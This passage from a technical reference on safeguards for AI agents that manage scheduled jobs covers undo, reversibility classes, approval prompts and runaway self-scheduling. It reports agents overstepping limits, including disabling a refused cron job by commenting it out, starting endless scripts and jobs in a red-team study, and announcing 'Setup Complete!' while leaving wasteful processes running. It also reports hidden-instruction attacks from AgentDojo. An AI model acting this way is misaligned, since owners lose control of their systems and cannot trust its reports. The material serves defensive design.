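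Hermes's read-only check, `hermes cron doctor`, also reports failed deliveries, late starts and jobs with no next run time. It returns an error code while any problem remains, so the owner can schedule `hermes cron doctor || alert`, where `alert` is a command that sends a message. However, it keeps reporting a late start until the job next starts on time. For a monthly job, that can mean a month of daily alerts about a problem that is over, and the owner may learn to ignore them.

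None of these checks would have caught the missing backups. The job started on time, deleted files without an error and finished successfully. Erman, Francini and Papadis (2026), in *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks*, warn of the same pattern in networks that agents manage, where a repeated action or a half-applied change can leave a service looking healthy. The owner needs a check on the result of the job, such as this one:

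```
[ "$(find /srv/backups -type f | wc -l)" -ge 25 ] || echo "Too few backups"
```

If cron ran this line every morning at 08:00, the line would print the warning six hours after the bad clean-up. Cron emails whatever a job prints if the machine can send mail, and GitLab's case showed that this is worth testing. The threshold of 25 allows for a few failed backups.

### Stopping a run in progress

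To stop a harmful Hermes job completely, the owner should cancel the current run with `hermes cron cancel` and then pause the job, because pausing doesn't stop a run in progress and cancelling doesn't prevent later runs. The emergency stop for all jobs, `hermes pause`, doesn't interrupt running jobs either.

When someone cancels a script, Hermes signals the script and the processes it started to stop, then kills any that don't. A cancelled agent run stops at its next checkpoint, so an action already under way may still finish.

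The clean-up takes perhaps a second to delete 27 files, so nobody could cancel it in time. Cancelling helps more with slow jobs. If a job sends one email a second to 5,000 customers, cancelling it after ten minutes spares 4,400 of them. The other 600 already have the email, and cancelling can't take it back.

Hermes sends no failure notice for a cancelled run, so whoever cancels it should tell colleagues that the work is half finished. Before anyone starts the job again, someone has to find out which customers have already received the email.

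### Compensation in reverse order

Some effects of a bad job can't be undone exactly but can be offset by a later action, which engineers call compensation. For example, a refund returns a customer's money, though the charge and the refund both stay on the bank statement.

In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem described the saga, a way to organise repairs. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) summarises the pattern and applies it to AI agents. A saga splits a long job into steps, each of which takes effect completely or not at all. The designer pairs each step with a compensating action. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, starting with the latest.

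Suppose a shop has a nightly job that handles repeat orders in three steps:

| Step | Action | Compensation | What may remain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Reserve the item | Release the item | Another customer may have seen "out of stock" |
| 2 | Charge the card | Refund the card | Two entries on the statement, perhaps a fee |
| 3 | Book the courier | Cancel the booking | Perhaps a cancellation fee |

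If the courier company rejects the booking, step 3 has had no effect. The job refunds the card and then releases the item. If it released the item first, another customer could buy it before the first had been refunded.

A lost connection is harder to handle than a rejection. If the courier's system doesn't respond, the booking may or may not have gone through. The job should check for the booking before the shop refunds the order, because otherwise a courier may still arrive to collect it.

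Compensation also depends on records from the original run. The job needs a payment's reference number to refund it. In Chang and Geng's travel example, the system saves the confirmation number, price, cancellation policy and cancellation deadline as it makes each booking.

No later step can really compensate for an email telling the customer that the parcel is on its way, so the job should send that email last, after every step that might fail. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, use a similar idea to score planned actions, treating a sequence as only as reversible as its least reversible step. They also caution that a planned undo sequence doesn't prove that recovery will succeed.

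A saga normally starts compensating when a step fails. The bad clean-up didn't fail, so a saga would not have compensated for it. For mistakes like this, the scheduler has to keep the records after a successful run, and a person has to start the compensation.

The November backups will stay lost, but the owner can partly compensate by pausing the clean-up for about 27 nights. By the end of December, the server will again hold about 30 backups. In the meantime, the owner should copy the surviving backups to another machine.

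Chang and Geng's tests provide little evidence about real compensation, because the problems involved schedules on paper rather than real bookings. In March 2025, Chang and Geng gave four language models planning problems and then changed the circumstances. In one problem, an accident near the airport tripled travel times at 1 pm. DeepSeek R1's new plan had a driver leaving for the airport just after 1 pm, although he had already arrived there at 12:40. Chang and Geng say that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, but they report no success rates, and the models are old. The driver's case is still a good reason to keep the list of completed steps in a log outside the model, because a model that gets the history wrong may compensate for the wrong steps.

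### An agent that undoes its own failed repairs

The experimental evidence for undo is better in cloud systems. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of four agents that repairs faults in software running on Kubernetes. One agent detects a fault and another diagnoses it, but neither can change anything. A third attempts a repair, and the fourth, the undo agent, reverses the repair if it makes matters worse.

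STRATUS decides whether a repair has made matters worse by calculating a severity score:

```
severity = w1 × alerts + w2 × broken service agreements + w3 × unhealthy machines
```

The weights `w1`, `w2` and `w3` are positive, and a complete outage counts as infinite severity. Before each attempt, STRATUS records the current state. It then runs at most 20 commands and recalculates the score. If the score has risen, the undo agent restores the recorded state; otherwise, STRATUS keeps the changes.

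The score may rise during an attempt. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the score starts at 15, rises to 22 while the software is offline for an upgrade, and ends at 11, so STRATUS keeps the upgrade. In another, a faulty software image raises the score from 15 to 30, and the undo agent returns it to 15.

STRATUS records each command on a stack, along with the object it changed and that object's earlier state. The undo agent needs no judgement because it only restores each object to its recorded state, starting with the latest change. STRATUS rejects commands that it can't reverse, or replaces them with reversible ones. For example, it turns a file deletion into a move to a backup volume, much like the holding area for old backups.

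Chen and colleagues prove from these rules that the severity after an attempt never exceeds the severity at the start. They assume that undo restores the earlier state exactly and that only one agent makes changes at a time. A scheduled job that starts during a repair could break the second assumption, because the lock in STRATUS controls only its own agents.

The rule also protects only what the score measures. Deleting 27 old backups would trigger no alert, break no service agreement and leave every machine healthy, so STRATUS would keep the change. The backups would survive only because STRATUS moves files instead of deleting them.

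Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two sets of simulated cloud faults, such as a service set to use the wrong network port. Using GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of the 13 problems in the first set, AIOpsLab, while the best competing agent solved 6. In the second set, ITBench, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 (50%), compared with a reported 9.2% for the benchmark's own agent.

They then removed parts of STRATUS and repeated the AIOpsLab test:

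| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full system, with undo and up to nine retries | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |
| Retries without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |

Retrying without first undoing the failed repair solved only one more problem than not retrying at all, so most of the benefit came from the undo. With 13 problems the exact percentages mean little, but a difference of six problems is large enough to take seriously.

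The ITBench result is weaker because in eight of those problems, STRATUS succeeded by restarting the affected software, which happened to remove the artificial fault. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting may not fix real faults. A mapping study, *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), also notes that evidence for safeguards such as rolling back agent actions comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

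GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model would probably need fewer retries, but returning to an earlier state still seems to help. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and a smaller version on 82 engineering tasks from a benchmark they put together themselves. Both models did better when they could return to a checkpoint, a saved copy of their conversation and files, than when they continued from where they were or started over.

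### Undo instructions from outside services

STRATUS can restore a Kubernetes object because it can read and write the object's whole state. It can't do this with a customer's bank account or a courier's order book. Only the bank or the courier knows whether it will reverse an action, and until when.

Gyawali and colleagues propose that services include an "undo context" in each reply, with the details needed to start the undo and any limits on it. Some services might allow an undo only within a certain time. Others might reverse an action but keep the payment, or offer no undo. A service that calls others would combine their limits, for example by returning the earliest deadline.

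In the repeat-order job, the shop might be able to release the item at any time and refund the card within 90 days, but cancel the courier only until 06:00. The whole order could therefore be undone without extra cost only until 06:00. If the job runs at 02:00 and the owner gets up at 07:00, that deadline passes before anyone could notice a mistake. Running the job at 17:00 would give the owner the evening to check it.

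This part of NaSh is a proposal that nobody appears to have tested, and it would require the services to cooperate. A job can already do part of this by logging a reference number, a cancellation method and a deadline for each outside action. The owner can then see what is still reversible without searching through several companies' terms.

Few systems for AI agents offer such an undo. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks. It found a rollback mechanism in only 27, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. Some of the 27 only restore an agent's own memory or compensate for a half-finished task. Even fewer can reverse an outside effect, such as a payment.

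The survey covers mostly research, so it doesn't show how many commercial products offer undo. A likely cause of the gap is that the benchmarks Ding and colleagues discuss score whether an action was correct but don't check whether the agent recorded how to reverse it. An agent can reverse an action later only if it made that record at the time.

### When running the job again makes things worse

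A job is safe to run again after a failed or doubtful run if it is idempotent, which means that running it twice has the same result as running it once. Setting a price to $20 is idempotent, but raising it by $2 isn't. The correct clean-up is close to idempotent, because a second run a few minutes later would normally find nothing to delete. A second run of the repeat-order job, however, would charge every customer again.

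A job can often avoid charging a customer twice by giving each payment a fixed identifier, such as `order-4417-2026-12-03`. If the payment company supports these identifiers, it recognises a repeated request and returns the first result without taking more money. The date in the identifier must be the day the run was due. If the job used the current time, a retry would get a new identifier and the customer would pay twice.

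The Hermes scheduler automatically retries a recurring agent job after 5, 15 and 30 minutes, but only if a network fault stopped the run before it made any call to the model. Nous Research says a retry at that point can't duplicate an effect. If a run stops partway and Hermes can't establish how it ended, it marks the run as `unknown` and leaves a person to decide whether to retry it.

OpenClaw retries recurring jobs after execution errors, with delays that start at 30 seconds and grow to an hour. Its manual doesn't limit these retries to runs that had no effect, so before anyone schedules a job that charges cards there, the job should have identifiers that prevent duplicate charges. But OpenClaw doesn't resend a message when it's unclear whether the message went out.

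When a scheduler restarts after a fault and can't tell whether a job has run, it must either skip the job or risk running it twice. Google's engineers generally prefer to skip it, according to their book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016). A skipped run is usually easier to repair. If a newsletter doesn't go out, someone can send it later, but nobody can take back a second copy from thousands of inboxes.

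Some missed jobs are worth running late. If the server was off at backup time, a late backup is better than none, and an extra one does no harm. By default, OpenClaw catches up on recurring jobs that it missed while it was offline. Users can turn this off with `cron.skipMissedJobs: true`, but only for all recurring jobs at once, so someone who runs both backups and invoices would have to choose one behaviour for both. Hermes lets users set a catch-up limit for each job that has a cron schedule.

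Restoring an agent to a checkpoint can also make it repeat actions that affect outside systems. Suppose an agent sends 500 of 1,000 invoices, runs into trouble and is restored to a checkpoint taken before it sent any. If it kept its list of sent invoices in its working folder, the restore removes that list too, and the agent may start again from the first customer and send duplicates.

Zhuang and colleagues say that AgentRewind can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. It restores the steps before the checkpoint from a log, without carrying them out again. For the steps after the checkpoint, the agent has only its own summary of the abandoned attempt. If the summary leaves out the 500 invoices, the agent has no reason to skip them.

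*ACRFence* (2026) deals with effects that agents repeat after a restore from a checkpoint. An identifier meant to stay fixed may not prevent these repeats if the model makes it up, because the model may write a different one the second time. The payment company would then treat the request as new. Ordinary code should build the identifier from the order number and the due date, and the log of completed actions should be stored where the restore doesn't affect it.

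## Which safeguards suit which kind of action?

Listing a server's jobs needs no safeguards, but editing the script of a job that deletes backups may need a preview, a gate, a person's approval and an undo path. An owner can choose safeguards for each action by rating how reversible it is. Waghmare and Sufi, who ran the earlier experiments on restoring files and databases, propose five reversibility classes for this.

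### Five classes, from no effect to irreversible

| Class | Criterion | What the agent may do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act |
| R1, restorable | The old state is on record, the agent's user can write it back, and nobody outside has seen the change | Act, then notify the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or stay within a budget the user approved earlier |
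| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort; includes changes to access, credentials and availability | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | The action discloses something, destroys data for good or has another effect that nobody can recall or make good | Never act alone |

A person can still authorise an R4 action. The classes don't measure how much harm a mistake would do. A job that wrongly charges 5,000 customers may be R2, because the shop can refund them, while a private message sent to one wrong person is R4.

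An action's class depends on its worst effect, assuming it works as requested. An unrated action counts as R4. An owner can lower an action's class to R1 by having the system save the old state, but only if the system confirms the copy before the agent acts.

Waghmare and Sufi add that saving a private file can't lower the class of any payments, disclosures or automation that the action triggers. This restriction matters for schedulers because a saved crontab lowers the class of the edit, but not of the runs that follow.

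An action's class can depend on the circumstances. In browser tests, for example, reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari.

### How reliable are the ratings?

Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI agents to software. They put 333 in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4.

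MCP already lets a tool's maker attach hints about whether the tool only reads, whether it is destructive and whether it reaches the outside world. The standard warns clients not to trust these hints unless they trust the source. Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into classes:

- a read-only tool becomes R0;
- any other tool that reaches the outside world becomes R4;
- a tool that stays inside a known system becomes R3 if it is destructive and R1 if it isn't.

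No combination of hints gives R2, so this translation has no place for actions like refunds.

They could compare the two ratings for 481 tools, and the ratings differed for 118. The hints put 85 of these in a higher class than the registry did, and 33 in a lower one. If an agent had to ask for approval before using any tool rated R2 or higher, an agent relying on the hints would skip approval for 20 tools that need it under the registry's ratings, and ask for it for 41 that don't.

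The hints are too coarse for a scheduler. A tool that pauses jobs would normally count as non-destructive and so be classed as R1, even if the job is the nightly backup. Hermes Agent puts all its scheduling actions into one tool, so listing jobs and deleting them get the same hints. For such tools, the registry bases the class on the broadest effect and lowers it only for specific, narrowly defined requests.

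The registry's ratings are drafts. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148, of which 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. Sufi is a co-author and approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI had proposed them, so the review wasn't independent. Disagreement was greatest in R1, the class that lets an agent change something without asking. Sufi raised the ratings of 30 of the 31 tools in that class and left one unchanged.

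### The replay of 2,158 recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi also used recorded runs from two benchmarks to work out the approval points, where their system would have made an agent stop and ask a person. AgentDojo plants hidden instructions meant to hijack an agent, and τ²-bench simulates customer service. Hidden-instruction attacks succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of these the attack could be traced to a particular action.

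| Rule | Attack actions that would need approval (of 29) | Approval points in 1,209 harmless runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask before the most severe actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before anything that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility classes with a session guard | 29 | 1,904 |

The session guard tracks the agent's actions. Once the agent has read any data, an action that could send data out counts as R4 unless its destination is on an approved list. The guard covered 11 additional attack actions, all because it treated a visit to a web page as a possible leak, since a web request can carry data in its address. When Waghmare and Sufi treated web visits as ordinary reading, coverage fell back to 18. The result is good evidence for monitoring web access but provides little evidence about the five classes themselves.

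The number of approval points is a bigger problem for scheduled jobs. Of the 770 harmless runs that originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without an approval request. A job that needs approval at 02:00 will probably wait until morning or fail, so the classes are more useful when an agent edits a job than while the job runs.

Saving the old state before each change removed only one approval point from the harmless runs, because few of the recorded actions were private file changes. It should help more with schedulers, where a job's definition is usually small, private and easy to copy.

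All the runs used one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody used the system in a live trial. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that they can't tell whether people would have answered the questions well or whether the system would have reduced accidents.

### POLAR scores the steps that would undo an action

POLAR, the system by Kang and colleagues that judges a plan by its least reversible step, works out how reversible an action is just before the agent takes it. For each kind of work, a person first writes down which tools reverse which others. POLAR then searches for undo steps and scores each one:

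| How the undo step relates to the action | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Reverses it exactly | w |
| Reverses it while some condition holds | w if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Partly makes up for it | w × (1 − loss) |
| No undo, because the action uses something up or affects an outside party | 0 |

Here `w` is the person's confidence in the rule, up to 1, and `loss` is a cost such as a cancellation fee. With a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1, the score is 0.855. POLAR refuses any action that scores below 0.80 or lacks a complete set of undo steps. It can also ask the user or just keep a log, but only the refusals have verified results.

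Kang and colleagues tested six small and medium-sized models on simulated airline, retail and telecom customer service. The average task score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain. On the airline tasks, four models gained between 0.11 and 0.18, but the two strongest scored lower. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, fell from 0.66 to 0.54.

In retail, gpt-oss-120B's score dropped from 0.46 to 0.21. POLAR blocked 150 of its attempts to return delivered goods because returns affect an outside party. Customers are often entitled to return goods, so these blocks plausibly explain much of the drop.

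When Kang and colleagues accepted only exact reversals, which the airline rules didn't contain, POLAR blocked nearly every change but still raised the task score by 0.087, about the same as the full version's 0.080. They conclude that the tests don't show a benefit from the search itself. They never ran the undo steps, and a higher task score doesn't prove that POLAR prevented any harm.

The method would have a further weakness on a scheduler. Resuming a job looks like an exact reversal of pausing it, so POLAR would probably approve pausing the nightly backup with a nearly perfect score. The rules cover whether the job is on or off, but not the backups missed while it is paused.

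### Changing a request halfway through

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts agent actions into four classes to study what happens when a user changes a request while the agent is working. "Idempotent" actions, such as reading a file, change nothing, though the word usually has a broader meaning. "Reversible" actions have an exact inverse, "compensable" ones can be made good with some loss, and "irreversible" ones can't be made good.

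The two schemes classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the agent can send a correction, whereas Waghmare and Sufi treat a deliberate message to outsiders as R4, even if someone can delete it later. For a scheduled report, the right classification depends on the contents, because a correction can fix a wrong total but can't undo the disclosure of another customer's medical details.

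Zhai and colleagues argue that an agent's "flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". If an agent has already sent invitations to an indoor dinner, even a perfect planner can't switch to an outdoor barbecue without extra work. This claim follows almost directly from their definitions, but it leads to useful advice. A better model can't reduce that extra work, so developers should provide better tools or postpone the steps that are hard to undo. Creating a scheduled job in a paused state is one way to postpone them.

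One measure of a task's reversibility is the number of idempotent and reversible tools divided by the number of all available tools. This ratio is a poor guide to a scheduler's safety. Most scheduling tools create, edit or pause a job definition, and these actions count as reversible, so the ratio would be high even if one edit could destroy every backup.

In 1,008 simulated runs with DeepSeek-V3, the user changed the request just after the agent's first hard-to-undo action. Going back only to the earliest action that conflicted with the new request discarded 0.78 completed steps on average, compared with 11.41 for undoing everything and starting again. Quality was about the same, at 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5 respectively.

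This test suited the selective method because each new request was written to contradict that first action. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the method still saved work but scored 2.07 for quality, no better than ignoring the new request (2.08).

### Classes for scheduler actions

An owner can rate an edit to a scheduled job by asking how hard it would be to restore the job's definition, what the runs the edit adds or changes could do, and what would be lost if the edit prevents runs. The worst of the three answers determines the edit's class.

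For the faulty clean-up schedule, the definition is R1 once the agent has saved the crontab. The extra runs are R4 because they delete backups that may have no other copy, which makes the whole edit R4. If the script used the 14-day holding area, the same edit would be R1, provided someone checked in time. This change to the script would also lower the class of later schedule edits.

The ratings and safeguards in the next two tables are this reference's own reasoning from Waghmare and Sufi's criteria. Nobody has tested them.

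| Action | Usual class | What raises it | What lowers it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List jobs | R0 | Posting the list where outsiders can read it (R4) | Nothing |
| Create a paused job | R1 | The agent can resume or run it without approval | Nothing |
| Create an enabled job | Class of the payload, at least R1 | A payload that deletes, pays or sends | Creating it paused (R1) |
| Change the schedule | Class of the runs it adds or prevents, at least R1 | Fewer backups or security checks; more deletions or payments | A payload that is safe to repeat |
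| Change the payload | Class of the new payload, at least R1 | Access to more data or tools than the job needs | A holding area; a read-only account |
| Change permissions or recipients | R3 | Output that will reach an outsider (R4) | Sending output only to the user's own private channel (R1) |
| Pause a job | R1 | The job protects data, security or availability (R3 or R4) | Resuming it before the next run is due |
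| Run now | Class of the payload | A second run would repeat a charge or message | Dummy data and a restricted account |
| Delete one job | R2 | No full copy, or outside systems use its ID (R3) | Disabling it instead |
| Replace all jobs | Highest class among the jobs it changes or removes | Someone else has edited the table | Only one job differs: use that edit's class |

Deleting a job is R2 rather than R1 because a recreated job has a new ID and loses its history. Resuming a job isn't in the table, but it should be treated like creating an enabled job because it can start a catch-up run.

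These safeguards assume that the agent saves the full definition before every edit or deletion.

| Action | Preview | Gate | Approval | Undo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List jobs | None | Show only jobs the user may see | None | None needed |
| Create a paused job | Full definition | Valid fields; no duplicate | Before anyone resumes it | Delete it by ID |
| Create an enabled job | Run dates, effects and output target | Dates fit the request; paths and credentials exist | From R2 upwards | Delete it; repair any run separately |
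| Change the schedule | Old and new dates for at least two months | Number and spacing of runs | From R2 upwards | Restore the old schedule, ideally before the next run |
| Change the payload | Comparison that includes scripts; simulated effects | Policy and account limits | From R2 upwards | Restore the old payload; repair any run separately |
| Change permissions or recipients | Names of recipients and added rights | List of approved recipients and rights | Always, except for the user's own private channel | Restore the setting and revoke new tokens |
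| Pause a job | Runs it will miss | List of protected jobs | For protected jobs, before the next run is due | Correct the job, then resume it |
| Run now | Simulated effects | No other run in progress; fire-time checks | From R2 upwards | Whatever the payload provides |
| Delete one job | Full definition and jobs that depend on it | Exact ID; confirmed copy | Always, with an offer to disable it instead | Recreate it paused |
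| Replace all jobs | Line-by-line comparison | Only the intended lines differ | Always, unless only one job differs | Restore only the changed lines |

OpenClaw's usual command for "Run now" forces a run. Adding `--due` starts the job only if a run is due, which suits an agent trying to make up for a missed run rather than add an extra one.

### Changing what a job does

An edit to a payload has the same class as whatever the new payload will do, regardless of the edit's size. The typo that deleted 27 backups was an R4 edit, although it removed only a single zero. Rewording a prompt that summarises the news for one person's private channel is R1, even though it may change much more text.

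The riskiest edits may not appear in the job's definition. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, someone had approved an action without enough information, often because the prompt showed the command but not its effects. Approving a routine-looking command such as `python3 setup.py` allows the agent to run whatever code the script contains.

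The same applies to the script behind a crontab line. A fire-time gate can detect an edited script by comparing it with a fingerprint that the owner saved when approving it:

```
0 2 * * * sha256sum --check --quiet /etc/approved-jobs.sha256 && /usr/local/bin/prune-backups
```

If anyone has edited the script since then, cron reports a mismatch and the clean-up doesn't run. The agent's account must not be able to change the crontab line or the fingerprint file without approval, or the agent could bypass the check.

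When a job's payload is a prompt, its class depends mainly on the tools and permissions available during the run. "Clear out backups we no longer need" is R4 if the agent can delete the only copies. If the agent's account can only read the folder and post to the owner's private channel, the worst the same prompt can produce is a bad list of suggestions.

### Pausing a job that protects something

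One command resumes a paused job, which makes pausing safe for a job that posts a daily joke. But resuming a nightly backup doesn't create the backups it missed. If an agent pauses the backup for ten nights and the database then fails, the owner may lose more than ten days of changes instead of one.

Pausing other protective jobs can also cause harm. Pausing a certificate renewal can take a website offline weeks later, and pausing a job that closes former employees' accounts leaves those people with access. Owners should therefore keep a list of jobs that an agent can't edit.

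An agent must still be able to stop a harmful job quickly, even one on that list. It can pause the job and alert the owner, because nothing is lost until the next run is due. If the owner hasn't answered by then, a backup that only adds files should resume, while a job that deletes, pays or sends should stay paused.

### What people catch and what they wave through

People can notice mistakes that no rule anticipates. The owner of the clean-up job wants one run a month and would probably object to a preview whose first runs are on 3, 4 and 5 December, even if nobody had written that requirement into the gate.

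In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The most common reason for stepping in, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Half had intervened because an agent changed more than they had asked for. Coded checks often miss such errors because each action is valid on its own. Sixty-five percent wanted agents to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

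In the same survey, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was nearly as high, at 61%, among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code.

Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers review more carefully. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and the survey can't establish causes.

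Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a planted dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it, whereas Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89% of the planted commands. Testers blocked about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in a practice environment with no projects of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual.

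The same habit seems to appear in ordinary work. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that people who repeatedly reviewed code from GitHub Copilot's agent became 9.1 percentage points more likely to approve it. The increase was 3.8 points for Devin. Approval rates changed little for Codex and Cursor, though these had few reviewers. Better code could explain some of the increase.

Frequent prompts also take time, and some users respond by turning them off. In 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the user's settings had approved actions automatically. Anthropic says business users of its automatic checker complete about 25% more code changes than others, but teams that adopt it early may already have been more productive.

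### Fewer questions with more information

How an agent asks for approval appears to affect how closely people review the request. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Some of those plans may be poor, but the difference suggests that people read a plan more carefully than a single command. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons were also less likely to approve destructive commands or production changes without close review.

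An agent editing a scheduled job should therefore ask once about the whole edit and show its effects:

```
Job:       prune-backups
Schedule:  every day at 02:00 -> first Monday of the month at 02:00
Next runs: 7 December, 4 January, 1 February
Effect:    deletes backups older than 30 days
Undo:      old schedule saved; deleted backups can't be restored
```

The scheduler's code should fill in the dates and effects that the owner sees before approving an edit. If the agent wrote them from memory, the owner might approve a description that looks right but doesn't match the actual edit.

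Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that prompts make clear whether an action can be undone. They also warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so a tool shouldn't treat ten approvals in a row as permission for an eleventh action. A user who says no should be able to rule out the whole approach. Otherwise, an agent refused permission to delete a cron job could disable it by commenting out its line.

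An owner can also reduce prompts by limiting what the agent can reach. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's claim that running Claude Code in a sandbox, an environment with restricted access, cut prompts by 84%. This works only if the sandbox is configured correctly. For a scheduler, the equivalent is an account that can create paused jobs and edit harmless ones but can't touch protected jobs.

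Permission given in advance can be unreliable. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by another researcher, Yan, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Policies the participants wrote stopped fewer unauthorised actions than approving each action or letting a model decide. Even so, people had explicitly approved most of the unauthorised actions that took place. A budget for R2 actions should therefore have a limit that code can enforce, such as $100 of refunds a night.

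Someone must also be available to answer approval requests. Anthropic says that when Claude Code is started from a script without a chosen permission mode, it denies any action that needs approval unless an existing rule or hook (a program that checks the action) allows it. A crontab line that starts Claude this way to tidy a folder may therefore do nothing. That is usually better than deleting files without permission, but the owner should decide which actions the job may take when approving the edit.

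### OpenClaw's 60-second grants

An approval prompt does little good if the wrong person can answer it or the agent can reuse the permission later. OpenClaw limits both risks when an administrator asks its agent to manage jobs. The administrator must be signed in to OpenClaw's control page and hold the `operator.admin` permission. The agent can then list, inspect, update, run or remove any job on that installation, including jobs someone else created in Telegram.

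Each operation needs its own grant, which works once, expires after 60 seconds and is valid only for the agent run that the administrator started. A message from Telegram or Slack never produces a grant, even if the sender's ID matches the administrator's. If a grant expires, the administrator has to ask again from the control page.

This protects against someone in a group chat posing as the administrator, and against an agent keeping the permission for later. It doesn't check whether the operation is a good idea. OpenClaw's manual doesn't mention a separate confirmation for each operation, so if the administrator asks the agent to "tidy up the backup jobs", the agent could probably delete the wrong job within the 60 seconds. The table's gates and approvals would still be necessary.

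OpenClaw is stricter about jobs that run shell commands. Administrators have to create these through the command line or the API instead of asking the agent in the control page. The grant also doesn't change the job's own execution rules, so permission to edit a job doesn't expand what the job may do when it runs. A scheduled run should receive no grant, because no administrator has started it from the control page.

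## What limits does an agent need when it schedules its own work?

When a scheduled run creates or edits jobs, nobody has asked for that particular change, and nobody is there to read a preview or answer an approval request. A mistake can also spread, because a new job may create others.

### How one job becomes 1,024

Suppose the owner of the server in the earlier example adds a nightly agent job with the prompt "Check last night's backup, then schedule tomorrow's check". The second instruction is unnecessary because the job already repeats. If the agent follows it by creating another nightly job with the same prompt, two jobs will run the next night, and each will create one more.

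The number of jobs doubles every night, so there are 1,024 after ten nights. An hourly job that first ran at 22:00 would reach the same total at 07:00, with the tenth round of runs.

Jobs can multiply even if the agent only occasionally creates a duplicate. If each run creates `r` more jobs of the same kind on average, one job becomes `(1 + r)^n` jobs after `n` periods. An agent that creates a duplicate in one run out of ten would have two or three jobs after ten nights, which is easy to miss, but about 117 after 50 nights.

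The number of jobs grows this fast only if the copies also make copies. If only the original job made copies, there would be 11 jobs after ten nights. If each run created a one-off follow-up instead of a recurring job, the number of jobs would not grow, but the chain would never end.

This doubling is calculated rather than taken from a reported incident. In a live test in February 2026, researchers saw agents cause a slower problem by starting work that had no end.

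### Two weeks with six OpenClaw agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how 20 AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make six OpenClaw agents misbehave. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, with email, a shell and the chat service Discord. OpenClaw let the agents act without a new message from a person through cron jobs and a "heartbeat", which by default starts the agent every 30 minutes with an instruction to follow the checklist in `HEARTBEAT.md`.

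Neither worked reliably. Scheduled tasks often failed to start, and some agents had no working cron jobs for the first few days. People had to restart jobs themselves or tell an agent to check its email. An OpenClaw update on 10 February fixed some of these faults.

The agents also rarely scheduled work for themselves unless someone told them to, and this didn't change after the update. The test therefore gives no evidence that agents flood a scheduler unprompted, but it used only Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, and newer models may take more initiative.

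The trouble started when someone asked for continuing work. A researcher who didn't own the agents tried four times to set off an endless loop:

| Request | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Check for changed files until nothing changes | The agent waited about three minutes and stopped |
| Write a timestamp to a file and watch for it to go out of date | The agent started two shell scripts that loop forever |
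| Compare notes with another agent | The agents stopped after about six minutes |
| Reply to each of the other agent's messages with a question | The agents talked for at least nine days, and one added a cron job with no end date |

An agent still needs a limit even if it can describe the dangers of its scripts. After starting the two scripts, the agent announced "Setup Complete!" The researcher then asked what would happen with ten files instead of one. The agent correctly answered that this would waste resources and be hard to stop later, but it left both scripts running and offered to build a larger version.

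The nine-day conversation used about 60,000 tokens, or roughly 280 an hour. That is cheap, which makes this kind of waste easy to overlook.

Shapira and colleagues were looking for failures rather than measuring how often they occur, and both agents in these attempts used Kimi K2.5. Two endless processes in four deliberate attempts are therefore weak evidence about ordinary use. The experiment grew out of a false alarm, in which an owner shut down an agent that seemed stuck in a loop with another. A person had been prompting the two agents every few messages, which the owner would have known if they could see what had started each run.

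### Limits in current systems

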